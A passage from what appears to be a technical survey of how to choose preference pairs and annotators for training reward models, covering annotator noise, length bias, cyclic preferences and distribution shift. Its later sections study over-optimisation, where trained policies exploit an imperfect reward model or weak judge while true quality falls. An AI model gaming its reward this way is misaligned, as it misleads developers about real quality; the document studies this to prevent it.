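The two altered policies need no extra training. If h and h₀ are the current and reference models' scores for the next token, the first uses (1 + β)h − βh₀ and the second uses (1 − β)h + βh₀. With β = 0.1, if training has made one token 20 times as likely relative to another, the first policy increases that ratio by a further 35% and the second reduces it by 26%. Generating a pair takes about as much computing as generating three responses normally, instead of two, and the number of labels stays the same.

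Near the best policy, this sampling also makes the labels' information matrix proportional to I, because the factors w and 1/w cancel. Feng and colleagues prove that, for any true reward function, the policy's shortfall is then of order k/n, where k is the number of parameters.

The rule doesn't generally minimise the trace, although they describe it as optimal. Suppose errors in one feature harm the policy nine times as much as equal errors in another, and each label informs one feature. Matching the information to I assigns 90% of the labels to the first feature and gives a trace of 20, the same as an equal split. The best design assigns that feature 75% and gives a trace of 16.

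Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with Anthropic's prompts. A Skywork reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. They sampled and labelled a whole dataset before each round of training in the iterative version, and sampled and labelled data at every training step in the online version. The table shows the penalised reward J, where higher is better.

| Sampling method | Iterative DPO | Online DPO |
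|---|---|---|
| Both completions from the current model | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight by DPO's implied reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the current model, one from the reference | −12.80 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

(The paper prints −8.96 for the third method in online DPO, but its reward and KL figures give −8.07. It ranks last either way.)

In the iterative test, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. These results are encouraging, but the paper reports no standard errors, and the preference labels came from a reward model that follows Bradley-Terry, which makes the test easier than one with human labels.

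PILAF can't improve the first batch because the current and reference models are still the same, so every implied reward is zero and the rule reduces to ordinary sampling. All the comparisons in the iterative test therefore come from the second round.

### Matching the criterion to the purpose

Developers sometimes want only to find the best of several finished policies. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) chooses comparisons that maximise the smallest separation between the best policy and any rival, relative to the uncertainty in that separation. This criterion resembles Zhao and Jun's, except that the order of the rivals does not matter.

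The criteria also differ in what a developer must know before using them:

| Purpose | Criterion or method | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model for many later uses | D-optimality, or average variance over realistic pairs | embeddings; for the average, a set of realistic pairs |
| The right winner in every pair of a pool | variance divided by squared gap | embeddings and estimated gaps, so some labels first |
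| The best of several policies | separation of the best from each rival | features of each policy and an estimate of which is best |
| A good trained policy, first batch | tr(I Σ⁻) | embeddings and the reference policy's probabilities |
| A good trained policy, later batches | PILAF | a partly trained model and its reference, with access to their token scores |

In ordinary post-training, the policy criterion is the natural choice for the first batch because it needs no labels. In later rounds, a developer can recompute I from the current policy to account for drift during training. PILAF changes which completions the model generates, and the trace criterion determines which of them to compare, so a developer could use both in the same round.

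## When annotators do not behave as the models assume

The designs so far assume that every completion has a single true score, that a fixed curve converts the gap between two scores into a win rate, and that labels are independent. People and AI judges violate these assumptions in several ways, and some of the violations are worst on the close pairs that many selection rules favour.

### Careless answers and ties

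Suppose annotators pick at random on 10% of pairs, perhaps because they have stopped reading. If careful annotators would prefer the first completion with probability p, the observed win rate is

q = 0.9p + 0.05

Putting q into the general formula for information gives, under Bradley-Terry,

information about Δ = 0.81 · [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)]

| Reward gap | Careful win rate | Observed win rate | Information lost |
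|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 23% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 88% | 43% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 77% |

Random answers most reduce the information from lopsided pairs. At a gap of 4, careful annotators produce fewer than two upsets per hundred labels, and random answers add five more. In the earlier one-feature example, the best gap therefore falls modestly, from 2.4 to about 2.0. A developer who kept the gap at 2.4 would lose only about 8% of the information.

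It is harder to measure how careless annotators are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, had ten people repeat a total of 75 judgements after three days. They chose the same response 68% of the time. They did so 59% of the time when they had first called one response slightly better and 74% when they had called it much better, though with so few repeats that difference could be chance. Careful annotators would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if every pair had a win rate of 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so repeating ordinary pairs can't separate carelessness from close calls. Repeating obvious pairs can, because at a gap of 4, careful people repeat their choice 96% of the time, while people who answer at random on a tenth of pairs repeat it 88% of the time.

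Some answers are random because the interface makes annotators choose even when they see no difference. In the memory study, which allowed the answer "about the same", annotators chose it for 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks, or 18%. Davidson's 1970 model, a common extension of Bradley-Terry (Butler, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*), adds a tie as a third outcome. Under this model, if a share t of annotators call two equally good completions a tie, a label carries (1 − t)/4 units of information about the gap. If the interface forces those annotators to guess, it carries (1 − t)²/4. With t at 18%, allowing ties therefore gives 22% more information per label on such a pair.

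Some inconsistency is systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where one person rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that users rated from 1 to 100, 20% of such ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings could partly be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless annotators also tend to err in one direction, collecting more labels will not average out the error.

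### Length and position

When two completions are about equally good, length often decides the label. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, looked at comparisons that people had called a tie but the judge had not. The judge picked the longer text in 68.7% of them, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

In Bradley-Terry terms, 68.7% corresponds to adding 0.79 to the longer text's score. This bonus raises the longer text's win rate by 19 percentage points when the two texts are otherwise equal, but by only about 5 when the shorter text's score is higher by 3. A rule that selects the most uncertain pairs therefore also selects the pairs on which length matters most.

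Evidence on whether human annotators prefer longer responses is mixed. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, found that people rated longer responses higher, more so when reading than when listening. In *Cheems* (2025), which built reward models for Chinese, annotators favoured the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones. This small average difference does not rule out a strong effect of length on the close pairs.

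The direction of position bias varies across studies and annotators, so no fixed correction would suit every case. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the text they saw first, GPT-4o in *Cheems* favoured the later one, and the human annotators in *Cheems* showed no significant preference. Participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study saw one response after the other and rated the second more highly.

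The remedy from design theory is blocking, which here means balancing the nuisance against whatever the developer wants to measure. Suppose a more thorough completion has a true advantage of 0.5 and a longer one gets the bonus of 0.79. If the more thorough completion is also the longer one in 80% of the labelled pairs, and the reward model ignores length, it will estimate the advantage of thoroughness at about 0.91. If the developer selects pairs so that the more thorough completion is longer in exactly half of them, the estimate falls to 0.43. This is slightly too low because mixing pairs where the bonus favors the more thorough completion with pairs where it favors the other one flattens the win-rate curve. Adding length to the model as a feature removes the remaining error. The developer can handle position the same way, by showing each kind of pair equally often in both orders, recording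 the order, and fitting a term for it.

The pool may contain few completions that are thorough and short. *JudgmentBench* filled a gap like this by generating new outputs. In its legal tasks the better output was usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse output at greater length and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the amount by which the lawyers' original preference for the better output exceeded chance. This assumes that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it. Preferring longer outputs isn't necessarily a bias, since a legal analysis that covers more edge cases has to be longer. Blocking can't determine whether it is one, but it gives the developer a separate estimate of the effect of length, which they can keep or subtract.

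Other cues are harder to balance. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, lists emojis, a confident tone and response speed among the things that may sway votes. A developer can at least remove the effect of speed by showing both completions at the same time.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that systematic errors on close pairs do serious damage. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Bradley-Terry predicts the opposite, because the label on a true tie is random whether or not it is reversed. One possible explanation is that annotators did have a preference on many of the pairs with small margins. Whatever the explanation, the result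 is a reason not to treat labels on predicted near-ties as harmless noise.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both score completions on a single scale, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. This property, called strong stochastic transitivity, can fail when people weigh different qualities in different comparisons, for example accuracy in one pair and tone in the next.

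Suppose completion A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, Bradley-Terry fits the labels perfectly but predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, when the true rate is 40%. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three completions the same score. The estimated scores therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to label, however many labels there are.

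Detecting the problem requires labels on all three pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A sum to zero. Here they sum to 3 · log 1.5, or 1.22. About 200 labels, split equally among the three pairs, give an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. One label per pair is not enough, because equally good completions often form a cycle by chance. The same caution applies to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which counts how often AI judges prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C.

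*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the property more strictly. It finds significant violations in every language model and dataset it examined, which no single ordering with independent noise could explain. One of its examples is a moral dilemma about whom to sacrifice, so the result raises more concern about AI judges than about people comparing answers.

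*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses a more general model that scores the pair instead of each completion, and the score changes sign when the two completions swap places. Such a model can represent circular preferences, but estimating it takes more labels. With 64 fixed features, a general score of this kind has 64 · 63/2 = 2,016 unknowns instead of 64, and a D-optimal design has to spread the labels over all of them.

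### One score for many people

Pooled labels can also form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the completions A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

More often, disagreement looks like a tie. Suppose half the annotators see a gap of 2 in favour of one completion and the other half see a gap of 2 in favour of the other. The pooled win rate is 50%, so a rule based on uncertainty keeps selecting the pair, although more labels will never produce a winner. Asking annotators to label the pair twice can distinguish this split from a true tie. In this example, the same person would give the same answer twice 79% of the time, while two people picked at random would agree 50% of the time. For a true tie, both figures would be 50%.

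Individual ratings vary a great deal. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, one person's rating of a response had a reliability of 0.24, which means that only about a quarter of the variation came from differences between responses. The rest came from differences between raters and from noise. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised the reliability to 0.74.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the mix of annotator types, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. A ranking helps because it records several choices by the same person. A developer also has to decide what to estimate, and the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues lists an average reward, a reward for each subgroup and a reward for each person as possible targets. A design that is optimal for estimating the average reward may assign almost no labels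 to a small group.

### Choosing the annotator along with the pair

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies D-optimality to pairs and annotators together. It assumes that everyone shares the same reward weights but that people differ in how consistently they follow them. Each annotator has a number β for each topic that multiplies the reward gap, as attention does in Xing's model, so the information in one label becomes

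β² · w(βΔ) · z zᵀ

The rest is the greedy selection with refitting described earlier.

Close pairs should go to the most consistent annotators and obvious pairs to less consistent ones. For a pair with a gap of 2, the factor β² · w(βΔ) is 0.105 for an annotator with β = 1 and only 0.071 for one with β = 2, whose answer is too predictable. For a gap of 0.5, the factor is 0.235 for β = 1 and 0.786 for β = 2. Here β plays the same role as the number of citations did in the one-feature example, so the most informative annotator for a pair is one for whom βΔ is near 2.4.

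The paper takes this as a reason to include non-lawyers when collecting labels on legal questions. That is sound if laypeople have the same reward weights as lawyers and their labels are just noisier (a lower β), but not if they consistently prefer fluent answers that are legally wrong, because then their reward weights differ.

In a test on PRISM, the researchers grouped annotators into 14 clusters and questions into 22 topics, and chose 5,000 labels for a reward model with 3,072 features. The model then picked one response to each question. The table shows the average score, out of 100, that people gave the responses it picked.

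| What the design chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotators only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Pairs only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Neither (random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Choosing both gave the best results, but choosing pairs alone did worse than random selection. The gains are also small. Random selection's scores at the two batch sizes differ by 0.56, though batch size should not affect them, and this difference is about as large as the full method's lead in the second column. A new project would also need labels to estimate each β before it could use the method.

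Some annotators can be language models. In *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a model answers each question several times and treats its most frequent answer as better than its least frequent one. The questions with the least agreement go to a more reliable judge, as do some on which its answers agree but which are unlike those it has already answered correctly. After four rounds, *COACT* scored 4 to 8 percentage points above the strongest competing method on reasoning tasks. It requires final answers that can be extracted and counted, which open-ended text doesn't have.

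Their theory is more widely useful. If AI labels are wrong at random with probability ε, each is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean label. With 20% errors, 1,000 AI labels are worth 360 clean ones. This discount is exact only at a tie, according to the information formula. At a gap of 2.4, a label with a 20% error rate is worth 15% of a clean one, so AI labels with random errors are best used on fairly close pairs. But AI judges tend to choose by length on close pairs, so the developer has to balance length in those pairs first.

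### Many labels from one person

If an annotator likes long answers, two labels from them both reflect that preference, so the labels are not independent and the second adds less information than the first.

*JudgmentBench* shows how much this can matter. Its lawyers made an average of 30 comparisons each, and a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. If all 1,530 comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error on that rate would be about 2.4 percentage points. The paper resampled whole lawyers instead of single comparisons and got a margin of about 4.5 points. The 1,530 comparisons therefore estimated the agreement rate only as precisely as about 430 independent ones would have.

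The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent labels in such clusters divides the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person. The lawyers' figures imply a ρ of about 0.09. If 306 lawyers had made five comparisons each, their 1,530 judgements would have been equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones. But recruiting and training each extra lawyer costs money, so the cheapest arrangement lies between the two.

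A developer can also treat each annotator as a block. If everyone sees the better-known model first in half of their comparisons, an annotator's habit of choosing the first text cancels out of the comparison between models. An adaptive rule can upset this balance by sending one person a long run of similar pairs. Fatigue seems to matter less in short sessions. In a study by Broukhim and colleagues, participants got faster over 20 trials, but their ratings did not drift.

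### Methods that do without Bradley-Terry

Some recent methods drop the Bradley-Terry model. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between true answers and cheaper judgements of which of two AI-generated answers is closer to the truth. Its semiparametric method replaces the Bradley-Terry model with a stronger assumption, that the true answer fully determines the preference. If the true politeness score of a message is 3 and two models guess 2 and 5, the annotator always prefers the 2. The researchers used this rule to generate the preference labels in their politeness experiment, so the experiment does not test whether annotators follow it.

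The method also needs some true answers, because its estimates don't converge to the right value without them. An essay or a piece of advice has no true answer, so the method doesn't solve the problem for most preference data.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) trains a policy without assuming a particular curve relating reward gaps to win rates. This protects against choosing wrongly between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, and against random answers that flatten the curve equally for all pairs. The method still assumes a single underlying reward scale, so it can't represent cyclic preferences, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

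*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) changes the quantity being estimated instead. It first estimates the win rate of every pair of models, then defines the scores as those whose gaps best match the log-odds, with every pair counting equally. These scores exist even if Bradley-Terry is false, and they don't depend on which pairs received the most labels. In the circle of A, B and C, all three scores are equal. However, the method needs an estimate of every win rate, including those of pairs that a D-optimal design would skip.

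### Keeping some labels for checks

The statisticians George Box and Norman Draper argued in 1959 that experimenters should choose designs that account for errors in the model as well as random error. A design that is optimal for one model often uses only the few kinds of measurement needed to estimate that model's parameters, so the data can't show whether the model is wrong.

In the citation example, each citation is worth 0.8, and the best design uses only pairs that differ by three citations. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, the observed win rate is 87.5%, and the Bradley-Terry estimate of a citation's value is 0.65. The model still fits perfectly, because one parameter can always match one win rate. Pairs that differ by one citation would have given an estimate of 0.71, and pairs that differ by six would have given 0.47. Only comparing estimates across different gaps would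 reveal the problem.

Saturated designs, such as the path from best to worst, have the same weakness because they contain no triangles. With more features than labels, a reward model can usually fit every label it was trained on, so a good fit is not evidence that the assumptions hold.

The remedy is to reserve part of the budget for pairs that the design would not choose. If 90% of the labels follow the D-optimal design, the whole set is at least 90% efficient by that criterion, whatever the other labels are, so a developer needs at most 11% more labels to match the precision of a fully D-optimal set.

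With a budget of 10,000 labels, the reserved 1,000 might be divided like this:

| Labels | Used for | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | the same person again, some days later | people often reverse their own choices |
| 300 | a different person on the same pairs | people agree with themselves much more than with each other |
| 200 | very lopsided pairs | more upsets than the model predicts |
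| 200 | all three pairs among three source models | log-odds that do not sum to zero |

In the citation example, 200 labels on pairs that differ by six citations would produce about 11 upsets, where the fitted model predicts 4. The triangle uses source models because 200 labels can test only one triangle, and a cycle among models affects more of the data than a cycle among three completions. The repeats should use randomly chosen pairs, since repeating pairs chosen by an adaptive rule would make annotators look less consistent than they are.

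Ghafouri and colleagues likewise suggest small sets of repeated items as an affordable check. Asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor substitute. Wu secretly swapped the responses that 50 people had chosen for the ones they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these problems too. Reversing 10% of the training labels at random lowered the accuracy of Wu's reward models by only 0.9 percentage points. A more direct test compares the fitted model with one that has extra terms. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) does this for home advantage in sport, and a developer can do the same for length and position. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of whether a set of comparisons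 fits any Bradley-Terry model. Such a test can reject the model without identifying the cause, so the developer still needs the repeats and the balanced pairs to decide what to change.

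## When the features of text do not behave as the theory assumes

Even with perfect annotators, a design can fail if the text doesn't fit the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes that each completion can be represented by a known, fixed list of numbers, and that the completions a reward model scores later will resemble those in the candidate pool.

### Features that change during training

A reward model learns its features as it trains. According to the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single score, and train the whole network on the comparisons. Every update therefore changes the difference vectors that the developer used to compute the design.

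A D-optimal design stays optimal if retraining only rescales or mixes the features, but it may not if the network learns to separate completions that it used to treat alike.

Suppose the features measure thoroughness and warmth, and the design splits the labels between pairs that differ by one unit in thoroughness and pairs that differ by one unit in warmth. The network then learns a third feature, whether the answer cites a real source. If only the more thorough answer cites one in every thoroughness pair, and sourcing never differs within a warmth pair, the difference vectors become (1,0,1) and (0,1,0). No number of labels on these pairs can show whether annotators preferred the thoroughness or the source.

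When the whole network trains, the difference vector is the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the parameters. Han and colleagues bound how far the information matrix can drift. If every gradient has length at most G and changes by at most H per unit of movement in the parameters, then a movement of δ changes the average information matrix by at most

2GHδ + H²δ²

With G = 1 and H = 0.5, this is roughly δ. The eigenvalues of that matrix sum to at most 1, so with 64 parameters the smallest is at most 1/64, or about 0.016. In the worst case, a movement of that size can remove all the information in some direction.

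A developer can check for this by recomputing dᵢ for the whole pool after each refit and applying the equivalence theorem. With 64 features, a largest dᵢ of 70 guarantees that the labels so far are at least 91% efficient. If the largest dᵢ rises to 400 after a refit, the guarantee falls to 16%, and the pairs with the highest values are good candidates for the next batch.

Last-layer designs with frequent refitting follow the same logic. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, smaller batches helped the D-optimal rules, but each refit updated both the win rates and the features, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. Their network also took fixed embeddings as input. They suspect the method works because these embeddings are already close to linear in the reward, and they ask whether embeddings that capture human values differ from those that are best for generating text.

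*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* avoids the problem by freezing the language model, to keep "unstable feature distortion" out of the comparison. In their film-review experiment, Han and colleagues computed the design once from the starting model and then trained every parameter, so the features could change. The design still beat its baseline, though the baseline was weak. None of these experiments compares a fixed design with a recomputed one while the whole reward model trains.

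### More features than labels

With 4,096 features, the limit of k(k + 1)/2 pairs for a D-optimal design is about 8.4 million, which is too high to be useful to a developer who can afford only a few thousand labels.

With fewer than 4,096 labels, the determinant is zero for every design, so D-optimality needs a prior. The largest GPT-3 model has 12,288 features in the survey's table, so its threshold is three times as high. For a network with billions of trainable parameters, no affordable dataset has enough labels.

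The prior then determines which pairs count as uncertain. Suppose annotators have already given 16 labels to near-ties that differ by one unit in thoroughness. The developer can buy another such label, or a label on a pair that differs by 0.1 in an untested direction. If each weight has a prior variance of 4, a label on the thoroughness pair multiplies the determinant by 1.06, and a label on the other pair multiplies it by 1.01. If the prior variance is 400, the factors are 1.06 and 2. The 0.1 difference may be only noise in the embedding, but with a vague prior the design would repeatedly select pairs with differences like it.

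Shoham and Avron (2020), in *Experimental Design for Overparameterized Learning*, explain why classical criteria struggle here. They study linear regression with a ridge penalty λ, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero. The expected squared error of a prediction has two parts:

bias² = (z · λ(M + λI)⁻¹η)²

variance = zᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹ M (M + λI)⁻¹z

The bias comes from feature directions that the data barely cover, where the penalty keeps the estimate near zero. Classical design focuses on reducing variance because the bias is small when labels far outnumber features.

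With 4,096 features, a prior variance of 4 for each weight, and 500 labels on near-ties that each test a different feature, the expected squared error summed over all the weights is about 15,400, of which variance makes up only 500. Minimizing variance alone would put all 500 labels on a single feature. The total variance would then be 0.008, since the other 4,095 estimates would always be zero and so have no variance.

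Shoham and Avron therefore minimise both parts. If λ is the reciprocal of the prior variance, the two parts add up to the average of zᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹z, which is the average prediction variance computed with the prior. So the criterion suggested earlier for reward models, an average over realistic pairs, already accounts for bias if the developer chooses the prior sensibly. Shoham and Avron tested their method on artificial data and images of handwritten digits, but its value for preference labels is untested.

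Most developers reduce the number of features first. Han and colleagues standardised theirs in the Anthropic experiment, kept the 128 principal components and added a small ridge term. Principal components are the directions in which completions vary most, such as topic or length. A wrong date in an otherwise identical answer barely changes the embedding. If the projection removes that change, the two answers have the same features and the design gives the pair no labels.

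Random projections, like those in Dope's experiments, make unrelated features look correlated. Two unrelated directions projected at random onto six dimensions have an average squared correlation of 1/6, so a label about warmth appears to give some information about accuracy. With 64 dimensions, the average falls to 1/64.

To find out whether a projection has dropped something important, a developer can have two people judge each of 100 pairs whose projected difference vectors are close to zero. If the projection kept everything annotators care about, these pairs are ties and the two people will agree about half the time. Agreement on 65 of the 100 would be three standard errors above what ties would produce. The last layer of a reward model is a better projection in principle, since training keeps the directions that predict labels, but it can keep only those that the first labels happened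 to test.

### Unusual completions

A D-optimal design allocates labels to every direction in the pool, including directions that exist only because some completions are broken. Suppose a reward model has 64 features and each candidate pair differs by one unit in a single feature. Of these pairs, 98% are spread evenly over 44 ordinary features. The remaining 2% are spread over 20 features that vary only when a completion is garbled, cut off or in the wrong language.

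| Rule | Share of labels on pairs with unusable text |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 2% |
| Smallest average variance over the pool | 9% |
| D-optimal | 31% |

Shortening the long difference vectors doesn't help if the unusable text has feature directions of its own, because it only rescales those directions and D-optimality doesn't depend on scale. Accounting for the lopsided win rates of these pairs doesn't help either, for the same reason. A prior helps a little, but the developer has to either remove the text before computing the design or use a criterion that averages over realistic pairs.

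*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) found this problem in models that answer questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of active selection methods did no better than random choice. The methods kept choosing groups of questions that the models could not learn, such as questions about text within an image. Removing more of these groups from the pool reduced the number of labels that active selection needed.

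A test with language models supports the same conclusion. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) sent annotators the prompts on which two models' answers had the fewest words in common. This consistently did worse than choosing prompts uniformly. But the goal was to estimate which model people prefer, and a reward model might still learn from such prompts.

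The completions in a pair still need some contrast. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) used a reward model to score ten completions per prompt and built one dataset from the two middle-ranked completions. Reward models trained on these similar pairs often failed to improve the choice of completions.

A rare direction can also be what a developer needs to test. In the earlier example with 2,000 questions, D-optimality did well because it found the one with a unique feature. That question would have the same geometry whether it concerned a rare medical emergency or consisted of broken markup, so an automatic limit on outliers would discard it either way. Simple filters for language, truncation and repeated text can remove most of the unusable text. Someone should then read the 50 or so pairs with the highest dᵢ before sending the batch for labelling.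 Neither filters nor limits on outliers seem to have been tested in a controlled experiment with preference labels.

### A second label or a new prompt

In an industrial experiment, running the same settings twice is a good use of two runs. The design formulas treat text the same way, so a pair allotted 1% of 1,000 labels is labeled ten times.

This is reasonable only if the features capture everything that matters about a pair. Suppose instead that the true gap is η · z + u, where u is whatever the features miss, such as the wrong date that a projection dropped. It differs from pair to pair, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Ten labels on one pair estimate η · z + u quite well, but they cannot separate the two terms. Ten labels on ten pairs with the same z average out u as well as the noise. For near-ties, the variance of the estimate of η · z is roughly:

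| Labels | All on one pair | Each on a different pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Three labels on one pair are worth about 2.1 labels on new pairs, and an unlimited number is worth only five. The difference grows with the variance of u, which the developer can estimate from a small set of repeated labels. With a variance of 1, two people would agree on about 59% of the pairs that the reward model scores as ties.

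The closest experiment comes from research on search engines. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) fixed the total number of labels that mark a passage as answering a query. It compared one label for every query with two labels for half the queries, three for a third and four for a quarter. The ranking of the top results got worse as the number of labels per query rose.

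Reusing a prompt with new completions is a milder form of repetition. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared training sets in which prompts could recur with sets in which each prompt appeared once. The sets without repeats gave slightly better results at moderate distances from the starting model.

Repeated labels are still the right choice when the winner of a particular pair matters, as in a test set. Even there, the gains from more labels per prompt can be small. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) held the number of comparisons fixed and varied the number of responses per test prompt. More responses made the test better at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but with a small budget this benefit soon faded. They did not significantly improve predictions for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

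For training data, the sensible default is to cover as many prompts as possible and label each pair only once, apart from the repeats set aside for checks. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this, which would fix the total number of preference labels and vary only how many each pair receives.

### When the policy leaves the pool

A design covers completions from the starting model, but training then changes what the model writes. Suppose one feature, the amount of detail, is normally distributed under the starting model, and x measures it in standard deviations from the average. Suppose also that the true reward is 0.5x − 0.05x², so detail helps only up to a point. Most completions in the pool lie close to the average, so a linear reward model fitted to them has a slope of about 0.5. Optimising that reward model moves the average of x to 0.5/β, by the formula for the best policy.

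| β | New average detail | Gain according to the reward model | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 6.25 | −1.56 |

A pool of 16,000 completions would typically extend to about four standard deviations, where the true reward is still rising. No pairs chosen from that pool would include completions from the range where the true reward declines.

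In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimisation using a stronger reward model in place of people. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from the stronger one.

A developer can detect the problem by having annotators compare new completions with old ones. The reward model's own score won't reveal it, because that score keeps rising. At β = 0.05 in the table, the reward model predicts that a typical new completion beats a typical old one 99% of the time, but the true rate is 50%, so a few dozen labels would expose the error. An AI judge may miss the same flaws as the reward model. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, policies trained against a weak judge often won more than 90% of that judge's comparisons, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more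 than ten points.

One option is to reuse the old labels, giving more weight to those whose completions the current policy is likely to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's completions is an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, so more such labels would not remove the error. Periodically refitting the reward model with these weights improved results on summarisation and chat.

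However, reweighting quickly becomes less effective as the average moves. In the one-feature example, 10,000 reweighted pairs give as much information as about 1,350 unweighted pairs after the average has moved by one standard deviation, and as about three after it has moved by two. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's completions throughout training, and the true reward rose faster than with an unadapted reward model.

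### Labelling fresh completions

The more reliable remedy is to generate new completions from the current policy and label those. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and a much larger reward model labelled the answers. After the first round, heavy optimisation drove the true score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive if each round of training restarted from the original fine-tuned model.

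The improvement held even when the reward model used only the latest 1,000 labels, the same number as in the first round, so fresh completions helped even without a larger number of labels. Training on the labels from all four rounds worked best, so old labels are worth keeping. Policies that had already over-optimised rarely recovered when training continued from them. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

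*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, updating a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after every 64 labels. Several small networks on top of the reward model estimate the uncertainty of each score, and these estimates guide the choice of completions to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000 labels on the starting model's completions. The tenfold saving reflects the combined effect of fresh completions, continual updates, a change to the training rule and the choice of pairs, so it does not show how much selection alone contributes. The labels came from a Bradley-Terry simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

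A developer can also widen the pool of candidate responses in advance. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws its candidates for each prompt from many language models, so some may already resemble what the policy will write later. This is useful when the developer must order all the labels at once.

To label fresh completions, the developer must hold back part of the budget for later rounds. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, with simulated labels, spending more of the budget in early rounds worked better. Gains also shrank in Wolf and colleagues' later rounds. Together, these results suggest using a large first batch followed by two or three smaller ones.

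Drift does not always lead to over-optimisation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen model for 100 steps on questions with known answers. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the policy never produced answers that the reward overrated on average. The run was short, however, and open-ended text offers more room for the reward to overrate answers.

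### A fixed share of random pairs

Reserving some labels for randomly chosen pairs protects against several of these failures. If a share ε of the labels goes to random pairs, the information matrix is, in every direction, at least ε times the matrix that random selection alone would give. The variance of any predicted gap is therefore at most 1/ε times its variance under random selection.

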